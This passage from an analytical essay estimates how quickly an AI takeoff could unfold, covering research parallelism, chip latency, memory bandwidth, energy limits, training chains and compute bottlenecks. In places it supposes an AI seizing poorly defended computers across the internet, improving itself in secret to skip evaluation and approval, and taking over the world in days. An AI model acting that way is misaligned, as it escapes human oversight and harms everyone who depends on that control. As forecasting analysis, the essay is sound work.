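where N is the factor by which the number of researchers grows, and λ is an exponent between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to double its speed. Economists call this loss the "stepping-on-toes" effect, because researchers who work at the same time may duplicate one another's results.

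| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 32 | 178 | 1,000 |
| 1 million times | 251 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1 million |

AI forecasters have assumed that the speed of writing code in parallel grows with the number of workers raised to a power of about 0.5. One forecaster used 0.4, which they described as around the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed came from studies of software projects. With an exponent of 0.4, fifty times as many workers write code about five times as fast.

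The evidence for any particular value of λ is weak. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies and noted that they vary so much that the size of the effect is hard to assess. The choice matters for a takeoff because, with a million times as many researchers, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.75 makes the speed-up more than a hundred times larger.

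A fixed exponent also implies that research could go at any speed, given enough researchers. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over.

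Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers a field can use at once, which better tools can raise. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents raises the limit for AI research. If such tools improve as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly, growth may still accelerate, but later and less sharply. If they improve slowly enough, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

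He thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so we could learn little about the other limit from historical data. AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. An exponent taken from human teams could therefore underestimate the gains from the first thousand copies and overestimate the gains from the next million.

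Trammell says researchers have barely studied how quickly this limit can rise. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. The results would show at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

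### A million copies or one fast copy

Suppose a research project would take one person 1,000 years, and its longest chain of dependent steps would take ten of those years. An AI company can run either a million copies of an AI that thinks as well and as fast as that person, or one copy that thinks a million times faster. Either option provides a million years of thinking per year. For simplicity, assume that the project needs no experiments and that the copies coordinate perfectly.

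The million copies need at least ten years to finish the chain, and for most of that time nearly all of them are idle. If all the work were parallel, they could finish it in 8.8 hours. The fast copy does all 1,000 years of work in 8.8 hours, one step after another. The next table varies the length of the chain and keeps the total work the same.

| Longest chain, at human speed | A million copies | One copy a million times faster |
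|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 9 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 1 year | at least 1 year | 8.8 hours |
| 10 years | at least 10 years | 8.8 hours |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 8.8 hours |

A fast worker can do parallel tasks one after another, so on these assumptions a crowd of slow workers can at best roughly match it. The crowd falls behind when tasks depend on one another, because it can't do them at the same time. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that models with many minds that are cheap to run, but no fast ones, leave something out.

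The exponent formula gives different answers for the same project. With λ at 0.5, a million copies are 1,000 times faster than one person and finish in a year. With λ at 0.4, they need four years. Both times are shorter than the ten-year chain, which illustrates Trammell's objection that the formula contains no minimum time.

A crowd has some advantages that the table leaves out. One mind may keep making the same mistake, however fast it thinks. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. Copies of a single AI share most of their biases, though, so a company would have to make them differ to gain this benefit.

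It is much easier to run more copies than to make each one faster, so companies also can't choose freely between the two. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each significantly more capable but thinking only four times faster.

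The same article considers a starting point of 30,000 AI researchers who each think 30 times faster than a human. They would need four months for the ten-year chain, although they could finish all the work in under half a day if it could all be done in parallel. A thousand times as many copies would still need four months. The fourfold increase in speed would reduce that to one month. More capable researchers might also shorten the chain itself by finding a more direct route to the result.

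## Finding the hardware limit that binds first

Several kinds of delay limit how fast a computer can get through a chain of steps. A limit "binds" if speeding up anything else would barely speed up the chain. To find which limit binds first, we need to know how much delay each step can have if the takeoff is to finish in a given time.

If the waiting time W is zero, a takeoff fits into a week only if D × t is below 604,800 seconds, or about 6 × 10^5. Two years allow about 100 times as much time, and a century about 5,200 times as much. Dividing each time limit by D gives the largest latency per step. The last column shows how far light travels in the largest per-step latency for a one-week takeoff, which is the furthest a signal could travel between two steps.

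| Serial depth D | Largest latency for a week | For two years | For a century | Distance light travels in the one-week latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 60 milliseconds | 6.3 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 18,000 km |
| 10^9 | 0.6 milliseconds | 63 milliseconds | 3.2 seconds | 180 km |
| 10^12 | 0.6 microseconds | 63 microseconds | 3.2 milliseconds | 180 metres |
| 10^15 | 0.6 nanoseconds | 63 nanoseconds | 3.2 microseconds | 18 cm |

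We can now compare these latencies with what hardware achieves. Erdil's essay gives the delays inside an A100 chip. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) puts the delay between chips at about 1 microsecond for a single message over a fast network. Eight closely linked chips need about 10 microseconds to combine their results.

| What each step has to do | Time per step | Longest chain in a week | In two years | In a century |
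|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle at 2 GHz | 0.5 nanoseconds | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^18 |
| Read from the A100's L1 cache | 21 nanoseconds | 2.8 × 10^13 | 3.0 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Read from its L2 cache | about 0.2 microseconds | 3.0 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Send a message to another chip | 1 microsecond | 6.0 × 10^11 | 6.3 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^15 |
| Multiply two matrices on an A100 | 4.5 microseconds | 1.3 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 7.0 × 10^14 |
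| Combine results from eight chips | 10 microseconds | 6.0 × 10^10 | 6.3 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^14 |

A chain of 10^15 steps fits into a week only if each step takes about one clock cycle. A chain of 10^12 steps leaves time for the chip to read from its caches at each step, but sending a message to another chip at every step would stretch the chain to 11.6 days. A chain of 10^9 steps takes less than three hours even if every step includes the slowest operation in the table.

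### Clock speed and heat

Clock speeds rose quickly until about 2004 and have hardly changed since. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Other manufacturers kept their clocks between 1 and 6 GHz and added more cores. The industry had forecast 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

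The obstacle was heat. The power that a switching circuit uses is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage:

P ∝ f × V²

For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could fit more of them onto a chip without raising its total power use. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004. The insulating layer inside a transistor was approaching a few atoms in thickness, and voltages could not keep falling.

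A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, doubling the clock speed takes eight times the power. By the same rule, two cores at half speed can do as much total work as one core at full speed with a quarter of the power. This saves power when the work can be split between the cores, but a single chain of steps takes twice as long.

Better cooling would not remove the limit entirely, because signals also take time to travel along wires. Markov writes that transistors caused most of the delay on a chip until about 2000, but that wires have become slower relative to transistors with each generation. A signal can no longer cross a whole chip in one clock cycle.

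### Reading from memory

Memory bandwidth, rather than clock speed, usually limits how fast a language model runs. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) analyzes a model with 7 billion weights running on an A100. At two bytes each, the weights take up 14 GB. The chip reads 2,039 GB per second from its main memory, so it needs about 7 milliseconds to read them all once. That limits a single conversation to about 145 tokens per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, the chip could generate roughly 20,000 tokens per second.

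Reading time grows with the number of weights, so it limits large models most. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which would take 69 milliseconds to read at the same speed. A chain of 10^7 tokens can take at most 60 milliseconds per step to finish within a week, so this model would be too slow. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for a model of this size at a few tens of tokens per second for each user, even on the single device with the fastest memory of this kind.

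Operators can tolerate this because the chip can read the weights once and use them to compute the next token for many users. Serving a hundred users together raises throughput almost a hundredfold, while each user waits about as long as before.

Several methods shorten the reading time itself. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts it to a quarter, about the same gain as Nvidia's two generations of memory speed improvements from the A100 to the B200. Many models also use only some of their weights for each token. Wafer-sized chips like those from Cerebras go further by keeping the weights next to the computing units. These methods can make t much smaller at the same clock speed.

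### Links between chips

An operator can also divide the weights among several chips, which then read their shares at the same time. But each chip computes only part of every layer's result, and the chips have to combine these parts before the next layer can start.

Suppose the model with 70 billion weights has 100 layers, and the chips combine their results twice per layer, or 200 times per token. The table shows how fast the model could write if each exchange of results took 10 microseconds or 1 microsecond. The table optimistically assumes that exchanges take no longer in a larger group of chips.

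| Chips | Time to read the weights | Tokens per second, 10-microsecond exchanges | Tokens per second, 1-microsecond exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 milliseconds | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 8.6 milliseconds | 94 | 114 |
| 64 | 1.1 milliseconds | 325 | 786 |
| 512 | 0.13 milliseconds | 469 | 2,990 |
| No limit | 0 | 500 | 5,000 |

With 10-microsecond exchanges, going from 64 chips to 512 makes the model less than one and a half times faster. Memory limits the speed with one chip, but with 512 the limit is the links between chips, so faster memory would help very little.

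Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reach a similar result in *Efficient LLM Inference*, using a more detailed model of how fast hardware could ever generate text for one user. They conclude that the exchanges must take around 1 microsecond, because otherwise fast memory is of little use. Hardware could then easily reach more than 2,000 tokens per second, but getting beyond 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

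Hardware that generates 2,000 tokens per second produces 1.2 × 10^9 tokens in a week, and at 10,000 per second it produces 6 × 10^9. If a takeoff needed a chain of 10^9 tokens, the hardware could just about complete it in a week at the lower speed. A chain of 10^10 would take 58 days at the lower speed and 12 at the higher.

Designers of older data centres paid little attention to these delays. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) explains that a trained model used to run on a single chip, and that designers of supercomputer networks cared more about how much data they could move than how soon it arrived. The paper recommends improving memory and the latency of links instead of adding computing power. It also points out that more memory per chip would itself reduce latency, because a model would fit on fewer chips and messages would pass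 through fewer switches.

### The speed of light

Engineers can build faster switches, but light still takes a microsecond to travel 300 metres. Signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower.

An AI that took over poorly defended computers across the internet would gain a great deal of throughput, but machines 6,000 km apart need at least 20 milliseconds to send a message one way. A serial computation that crossed that distance at every step could complete only 30 million steps in a week. The AI would have to keep each line of thought within one building or region and use distant computers for work that rarely needs to be combined.

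Distance also limits parallel work, as the mathematician Fisher showed in a 1988 result that Markov describes. After t steps, a result can depend only on processors close enough for their signals to have arrived. On a flat surface, the number of such processors grows as t², and each has done at most t steps, so together they have done at most about t³ steps of work. A job of 10^24 steps therefore takes at least about 10^8 steps in sequence, however many processors share it. If the processors fill a three-dimensional space, the minimum is about 10^6. These figures ignore constant factors, and both are far too small to matter for a takeoff that lasts a week. However, they mean that no physical computer can run a large job entirely in parallel.

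Commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* disagree about how much speed the distances would leave. The chip engineer who put the brain's effective clock at about 1,000 Hz proposed a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in a neural network. It would run at the chip's full clock speed, one to two million times faster than the brain. The engineer estimates that an H100 has about 560,000 multipliers, so a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100.

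Another participant answered that a network with 10^15 connections would need a chip of about 2 square kilometres. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock could synchronise such a chip only about 300,000 times per second. That is 300 times the brain's rate instead of a million times. The layers would also have to run one after another, so the chip would need more than one cycle to finish its work.

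The engineer replied that a modern chip doesn't need a single clock. The multipliers could be spread over some 10,000 chips, with optical links between them and a separate cluster for each layer. The other participant suspected the delay per token would be about the same.

We can check this with the engineer's figure of 187 layers. Dividing two square kilometres of silicon among them gives each layer about 10,000 square metres, or a square 100 metres wide. Light crosses that square in a third of a microsecond, so each layer could run about 3,000 times faster than a one-millisecond step in the brain. Separate clusters would run ten times faster than the single clock, but still fall far short of a millionfold speed-up.

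The network with 175 billion connections allows a larger speed-up, about 230,000, because each of its layers would need a square only 1.3 metres wide, which light crosses in about 4 nanoseconds. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances further if engineers could cool the stack.

Cost would probably limit the hardware before the speed of light did. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because the same silicon brings in more money in slower systems that share it among many tasks.

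### Energy

The engineer Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is slow because running slowly saves energy. The brain uses about 10 watts, and he thinks evolution has made it efficient, since living cells carry out most of their basic operations close to the limits of thermodynamics.

Cannell was responding to Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. By Cannell's figures, the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second at 10^-13 joules each. A millionfold improvement would leave 10^-19 joules per operation, about 35 times the minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. But a synaptic operation has to read a stored value, multiply it and write a result, which involves many bits. Cannell concludes that no conventional computer could do this reliably on so little energy.

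One critic replied that the limit hardly matters, because an AI could use more chips and might also develop optical links or reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits. Cannell answered that manufacturers need time to make more chips, and that the other technologies would have large disadvantages, such as size or cost.

If Cannell is right that the brain is slow to save power, a machine with a large power supply should be able to think faster. An H100 uses 700 watts to do about as many operations per second as a brain. If power rises in proportion to speed, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a brain needs 7 megawatts, and one that thinks a million times faster needs 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. A wealthy company could supply 7 megawatts to a single AI. But that AI would run on 10,000 chips, and the links between them would probably limit its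 speed before the power supply did. Energy therefore limits how many fast AIs can run at once more than it limits the speed of one.

Yudkowsky argued that a builder who can run a billion operations per second in series should need fewer operations in total to do the same thinking than one who can run only a hundred. Cannell also objected to this argument, replying that a program which runs one instruction per cycle leaves nearly all of a large chip's around 100 billion transistors unused. In the same cycle, the chip could do hundreds of thousands of simple multiplications for a neural network.

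A reader objected that long, fast chains of serial steps still make some algorithms possible that a brain could hardly run. Such algorithms are clearly useful for arithmetic with large numbers, but nobody has shown that they are useful for research in general. The most capable AI systems so far are neural networks that do a great deal of parallel work in each step, which fits Cannell's view better than Yudkowsky's.

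### How far physics would allow computers to go

Physicists have derived limits that apply to any computer, whatever its design. Two of them concern energy.

Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.85 × 10^-21 joules. The principle applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because different inputs can give the same output, whereas a NOT gate doesn't, because its input can be recovered from its output. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation using only operations that lose no information.

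The Margolus–Levitin theorem sets a minimum time for a step. A physical system with average energy E needs at least

t = πħ ÷ 2E

to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The computer must contain this energy but doesn't have to turn it into heat.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass. That computer could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates would make each gate slower and leave the total unchanged, so a designer could choose between a few very fast gates and many slower ones. But the machine would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

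His figure for ordinary matter is more useful. If atoms stored the bits and interacted through their normal electric and magnetic forces, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second. A chain of 10^15 steps would then take one second, and a chain of 10^19 under three hours. But light travels only 0.3 micrometres in the time each step takes, so a step could use only information stored within that distance.

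| Limit | Minimum set by physics | Present hardware | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (Landauer) | 2.85 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased | 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation on an H100 | 250 million |
| Time per step in ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10^-15 seconds | 5 × 10^-10 seconds per cycle at 2 GHz | 500,000 |
| Message over 10 metres (speed of light) | 33 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond | 30 |

The first gap is somewhat exaggerated, because an arithmetic operation on a real chip erases many bits. Even so, present machines are much closer to the limit set by the speed of light than to either energy limit. For an AI spread over many chips, the time signals take to travel between them is therefore the fundamental limit most likely to matter.

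Markov warns against using the energy limits as forecasts. Calculations of this kind predicted that Moore's law would last another 150 or even 600 years, while the chip industry expected 10 to 20. Fundamental limits can show that a takeoff of under a week doesn't violate the laws of physics, but a chip that reaches those limits may be impossible to build.

### Training as a chain of updates

Training is also partly serial. The computer takes a batch of text, works out how to change the weights so that the model predicts this text better, and changes them. The next update starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until the previous one finishes. Within each update, the batch passes through the layers one after another and then back in reverse order.

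Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this structure to calculate the largest model that anyone could train in a given time, even with unlimited chips. Their minimum training time is

minimum time = (tokens ÷ batch size) × 4L × t

where L is the number of layers and t is the time for one matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it. The 4 is there because each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back.

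With 100 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion updates fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 9 × 10^15 tokens. Under a common rule of thumb, a model has one weight for every 20 training tokens, and each token takes about six arithmetic operations per weight. The largest possible run is therefore about 2 × 10^31 operations, or 200,000 times as many as the largest run of 2024.

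Training becomes inefficient long before that point. In three-month runs above roughly 2 × 10^28 operations, H100 chips spend more and more of their time moving data. A developer can compensate by buying more chips and links, at a rising cost, until latency becomes the limit and extra chips no longer help.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated these limits for three-month training runs. In their formulas, the size of the largest run grows with the square of the time allowed, because a longer run can use both a larger model and more text. The table applies this relationship to shorter runs.

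| Length of the run | Largest efficient run on H100 chips | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 × 10^28 operations | 2 × 10^31 operations |
| One week | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^29 |
| One day | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^27 |

An AI could therefore retrain itself from scratch in a week, at the scale of the largest training run of 2024, without coming near the latency limit. It would need about 165,000 H100s running at full speed. A run of 10^29 operations would need at least 165 million, so most developers would run out of chips well before reaching the latency limit. If the AI had to train several successors in a row within the week, each run would get only a fraction of that time, and the limits would scale with the square of that fraction.

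Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their results could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. They think better links could extend the limits about a hundredfold. Larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could extend them much more, because both shorten the chain of serial steps.

Larger batches help only up to a point, which researchers call the critical batch size. An update based on more text points more reliably in the right direction, but once the direction is clear, further text adds little. McCandlish and colleagues proposed the formula

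progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + c/b)

where b is the batch size and c is the critical batch size. When b equals c, an update makes half of the maximum progress. With a batch ten times larger, it makes 91%. The developer needs only 1.8 times fewer updates but has to process 5.5 times as much text.

Later work gives a better idea of how long the chain is. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical size grows as training goes on. Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. *Seesaw* (2025) reports that many recent large training runs have done this to save time. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of updates needed to reach a given quality depends mainly on the amount of training text and hardly at all on the size of the model. A larger model may still have more layers, which make each update take longer.

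The chain can also grow when developers run short of new text and reuse what they have. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) considers a model with 70 billion weights trained repeatedly on the same 10 trillion tokens. Reaching nearly the best result would take about 340 million updates. At the minimum of 3.6 milliseconds per update, training would take two weeks, even with unlimited chips. At one second per update, it would take almost 11 years. Larger batches could shorten the chain but might make the model worse.

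### How much faster hardware could contribute

As a teenager, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen if computing speeds doubled every eighteen months and computers were doing the research. By 2013, he no longer expected this feedback to matter much. He wrote that hardware speed would probably not be "a key ongoing factor" in an intelligence explosion, and pointed out that even Intel's new factories had barely increased serial speeds since 2004. If clock speeds had doubled every eighteen months from 2004 to 2026, they would now be about 26,000 times what they were in 2004.

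He expected better algorithms to contribute more. He thought the first AI that humans design would probably waste a great many serial steps, so it could think much faster once it removed them. Removing them would lower D and leave t unchanged. He also thought an AI would spread to more of the existing hardware rather than wait for new chips, which take a long time to make.

Yudkowsky also considered an AI that already uses a large share of the world's computing power and still thinks slowly. It could not easily get more hardware, but he thought it would have more to gain from better algorithms, because its slowness would suggest its current ones are poor. He was unsure whether deliberately building such an AI would give people more time to react.

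Progress since 2013 partly supports him. Clock speeds have stayed within the old range, but token speeds have risen because engineers have reduced the time that chips spend waiting for data. Some of this gain is still to come. Claude Fable 5.1 writes 69 tokens per second, and Davies and colleagues consider 2,000 easily achievable. If their result applies to a model that large, a model of its kind could run about 29 times faster and do two years of uninterrupted sequential thinking in 25 days. At 10,000 tokens per second, it would be 145 times faster and would need five days. But an AI could make this gain only once, because the delays between chips would then block any further increase.

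## Adding the time spent waiting for training, experiments and factories

An AI that has finished thinking still has to train and test its successor, and it may have to wait for permission or new chips. These delays make up the waiting time W, and the takeoff can't be shorter than W however fast the AI thinks.

To estimate W, we list everything that one round of improvement has to wait for, and drop whatever can happen while the AI is thinking or while another delay is already running. If a training run takes 90 days and builders can finish a data centre in the same 90 days, the round waits 90 days, not 180. We then multiply the result by the number of rounds that must follow one another. If every round is alike, the duration is

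T = n × (d × t + w)

where n is the number of rounds, d is the serial depth of one round, t is the latency per step and w is the waiting time of one round.

### How long the slow steps take

Researchers try out ideas in test runs before they commit to a full training run, and these tests use most of the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The length of a test depends on how much computing it needs and how many chips it gets. A test that needs 1% as much computing as a three-month run takes 22 hours on the same chips, but three months on 1% of them.

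Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to the pseudonymous commentator gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Ten such runs in a row would take two and a half to three and a third years. A developer with 13 times as many chips could in principle finish a three-month run in a week, because training runs are still far from the speed limit set by latency.

Some improvements need no new training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, make models three times more efficient each year. An AI could make such changes within hours.

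Careful evaluation takes weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The figure is only a rough guide, because METR was assessing a company's research rather than a single model.

Human approval can add a similar delay even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on authorising it almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

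New hardware probably adds the longest wait. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gives a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. If a takeoff needed ten times the world's present supply, the wait would be about 23 months at the first rate and 30 months at the second. A single company could increase its own supply tenfold sooner by buying a larger share of the chips.

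Not all of these delays apply to every takeoff. Evaluation and approval delay only developers who accept them, and an AI that improved itself in secret would skip both. It would still need computers for its tests and training runs.

### Ten generations of AI

Suppose a takeoff requires ten generations of AI, each of which designs the next. Designing a generation takes 300 days of thinking at the present speed, followed by a fixed wait for training and testing. The table shows the total time for all ten.

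| Thinking speed | Wait of a day per generation | Wait of a month | Wait of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 8.2 years | 9 years | 18.2 years |
| 10 times faster | 310 days | 1.6 years | 10.8 years |
| 100 times faster | 40 days | 330 days | 10.1 years |
| 1,000 times faster | 13 days | 303 days | 10 years |
| 1 million times faster | 10 days | 300 days | 10 years |

Once thinking takes less time than waiting, even infinitely fast thinking can at most halve the total time. If the wait is a day, thinking reaches this point when the AI thinks 300 times faster than at present. If the wait is a month, it does so at 10 times, and if the wait is a year, thinking already takes less time than waiting.

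None of the takeoffs in the table lasts less than a week. Ten generations fit into a week only if the wait for each is less than 17 hours, so a full training run of several months rules out a takeoff that short. If two generations were enough, the wait for each could be up to three and a half days.

The wait could also shrink with each generation. If the first wait is a month and each later one is half as long as the one before, the ten waits add up to about 60 days instead of 300. More efficient training methods could shorten the waits this way, because the same training would need less computing. But developers have usually used such gains to train larger models, which keeps the runs long.

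### Slow instruments

Research outside computing often depends on physical instruments, and a takeoff might need some of this research, for instance to invent better chips. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper discusses the objection that fast thinking may be useless without fast sensors and manipulators.

He accepted that the objection holds in some fields. Particle physicists wait for accelerators, and astronomers wait for space telescopes. He wrote that if all astronomers thought twice as fast, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematics, at the other extreme, depends almost entirely on how fast mathematicians think.

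Yudkowsky thought most research is limited by thinking. Many laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, which would make no sense if the instruments were the bottleneck. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute of their instruments' time.

This is good evidence about laboratories where people work at human speed, but it doesn't extend to much faster researchers. A laboratory open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week could do about four times as much work if its instruments ran day and night. Researchers who thought a thousand times faster would soon be waiting for the instruments, as astronomers now wait for telescopes.

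Yudkowsky replied that investment moves to whatever is slowest. Nobody can buy faster brains for researchers, so there has been little reason to pay for much faster instruments. If instruments were the slowest step, improving them would bring the highest return. But he acknowledged that building an instrument takes much longer than rewriting a program. Instruments could therefore still limit the speed of a takeoff, even after all the money had moved to them.

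He compared this delay to the delayed neutrons in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, at Chicago in 1942, about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products. The chain reaction could not grow without them, so its output doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied at the same rate per generation, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster. A few slow experiments could slow a takeoff in the same way, even if nearly all of its steps were fast.

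Finally, Yudkowsky argued that an AI might need few experiments. It could learn much more than people do from existing data, and it could order proteins from laboratories that already sell them. If it could work out how proteins fold by thought alone, he expected molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) to follow very soon.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 has since made accurate predictions of protein structures routine, but molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. This suggests that predicting a structure was a smaller part of the problem than Yudkowsky's example implied, though it doesn't refute him, since he had a far more capable AI in mind.

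To illustrate such a takeoff, he imagined an AI that needs four days to take over the world and complains of having waited "twenty thousand subjective years" for its proteins. Twenty thousand years are 7.3 million days, so this AI would think about 1.8 million times faster than a person. Its speed wouldn't make the proteins arrive sooner. An AI that thought a thousand times more slowly would experience the wait as 20 years, but would also receive the proteins after four days. If the first order failed and the AI had to place a second, the two would take more than a week.

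### The dispute over computing power

The slow step in AI research is running experiments on computers. If AIs took over all the research at a company with a fixed supply of chips, they could propose far more experiments than the chips could run, and most of the proposals would wait in a queue.

Forecasters disagree about whether this queue would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without new hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish this from explosions that also involve better chips or more chip factories. A software explosion is the fastest type because it doesn't have to wait for manufacturing.

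Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the formula

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight α measures how much computing power matters, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits progress. In that case, as L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the L term shrinks to zero and Y approaches a cap of α^(1/ρ).

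The table shows how much faster software progress would be with more research labour and the same computing power, if α is 0.5.

| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | No cap |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software explosion would probably end early. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so Epoch AI cited a study of US manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, quotes this argument and tries to answer it. Davidson says economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a cap between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

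These caps limit how short a takeoff can be. Suppose that a takeoff amounts to ten years of software progress at today's pace, which is only a guess. Finishing it in a week would require progress about 520 times faster, which the cap allows only if ρ is above roughly −0.11. With ρ at −0.2, the takeoff would take at least 16 weeks, and with ρ at −0.4, at least 21 months. The real times would be longer, because ideas become harder to find as research advances.

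Davidson thinks the economic estimates are weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a takeoff could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

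He replies that research needs experiments, and that computing power is only a means to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The second input would therefore grow during the takeoff too, although the formula holds it fixed.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase how many of these can be run. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed.

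He also finds the caps themselves implausible. He thinks a company with unlimited researchers of unlimited ability could run smaller tests, design them better, stop failing ones early and improve every part of its software. He considers a cap below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He formed this judgement partly by talking to AI researchers, and a sceptic could still accept a low cap.

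A commenter found a different weakness in the formula. A company with today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks slowly, could apply the same formula with itself as the starting point and conclude that billions of brilliant researchers would make it only six times faster. The cap depends on whether a company is already short of chips or still short of researchers, and we can't work out which from the formula.

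Davidson concludes that limited computing power would probably not stop a software explosion early on but might do so later. Under his own range for ρ, though, it would start to slow progress fairly soon. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 32 times faster if ρ is 0 but only 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI software becomes at least 100,000 times more efficient in less than a year without more hardware.

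### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

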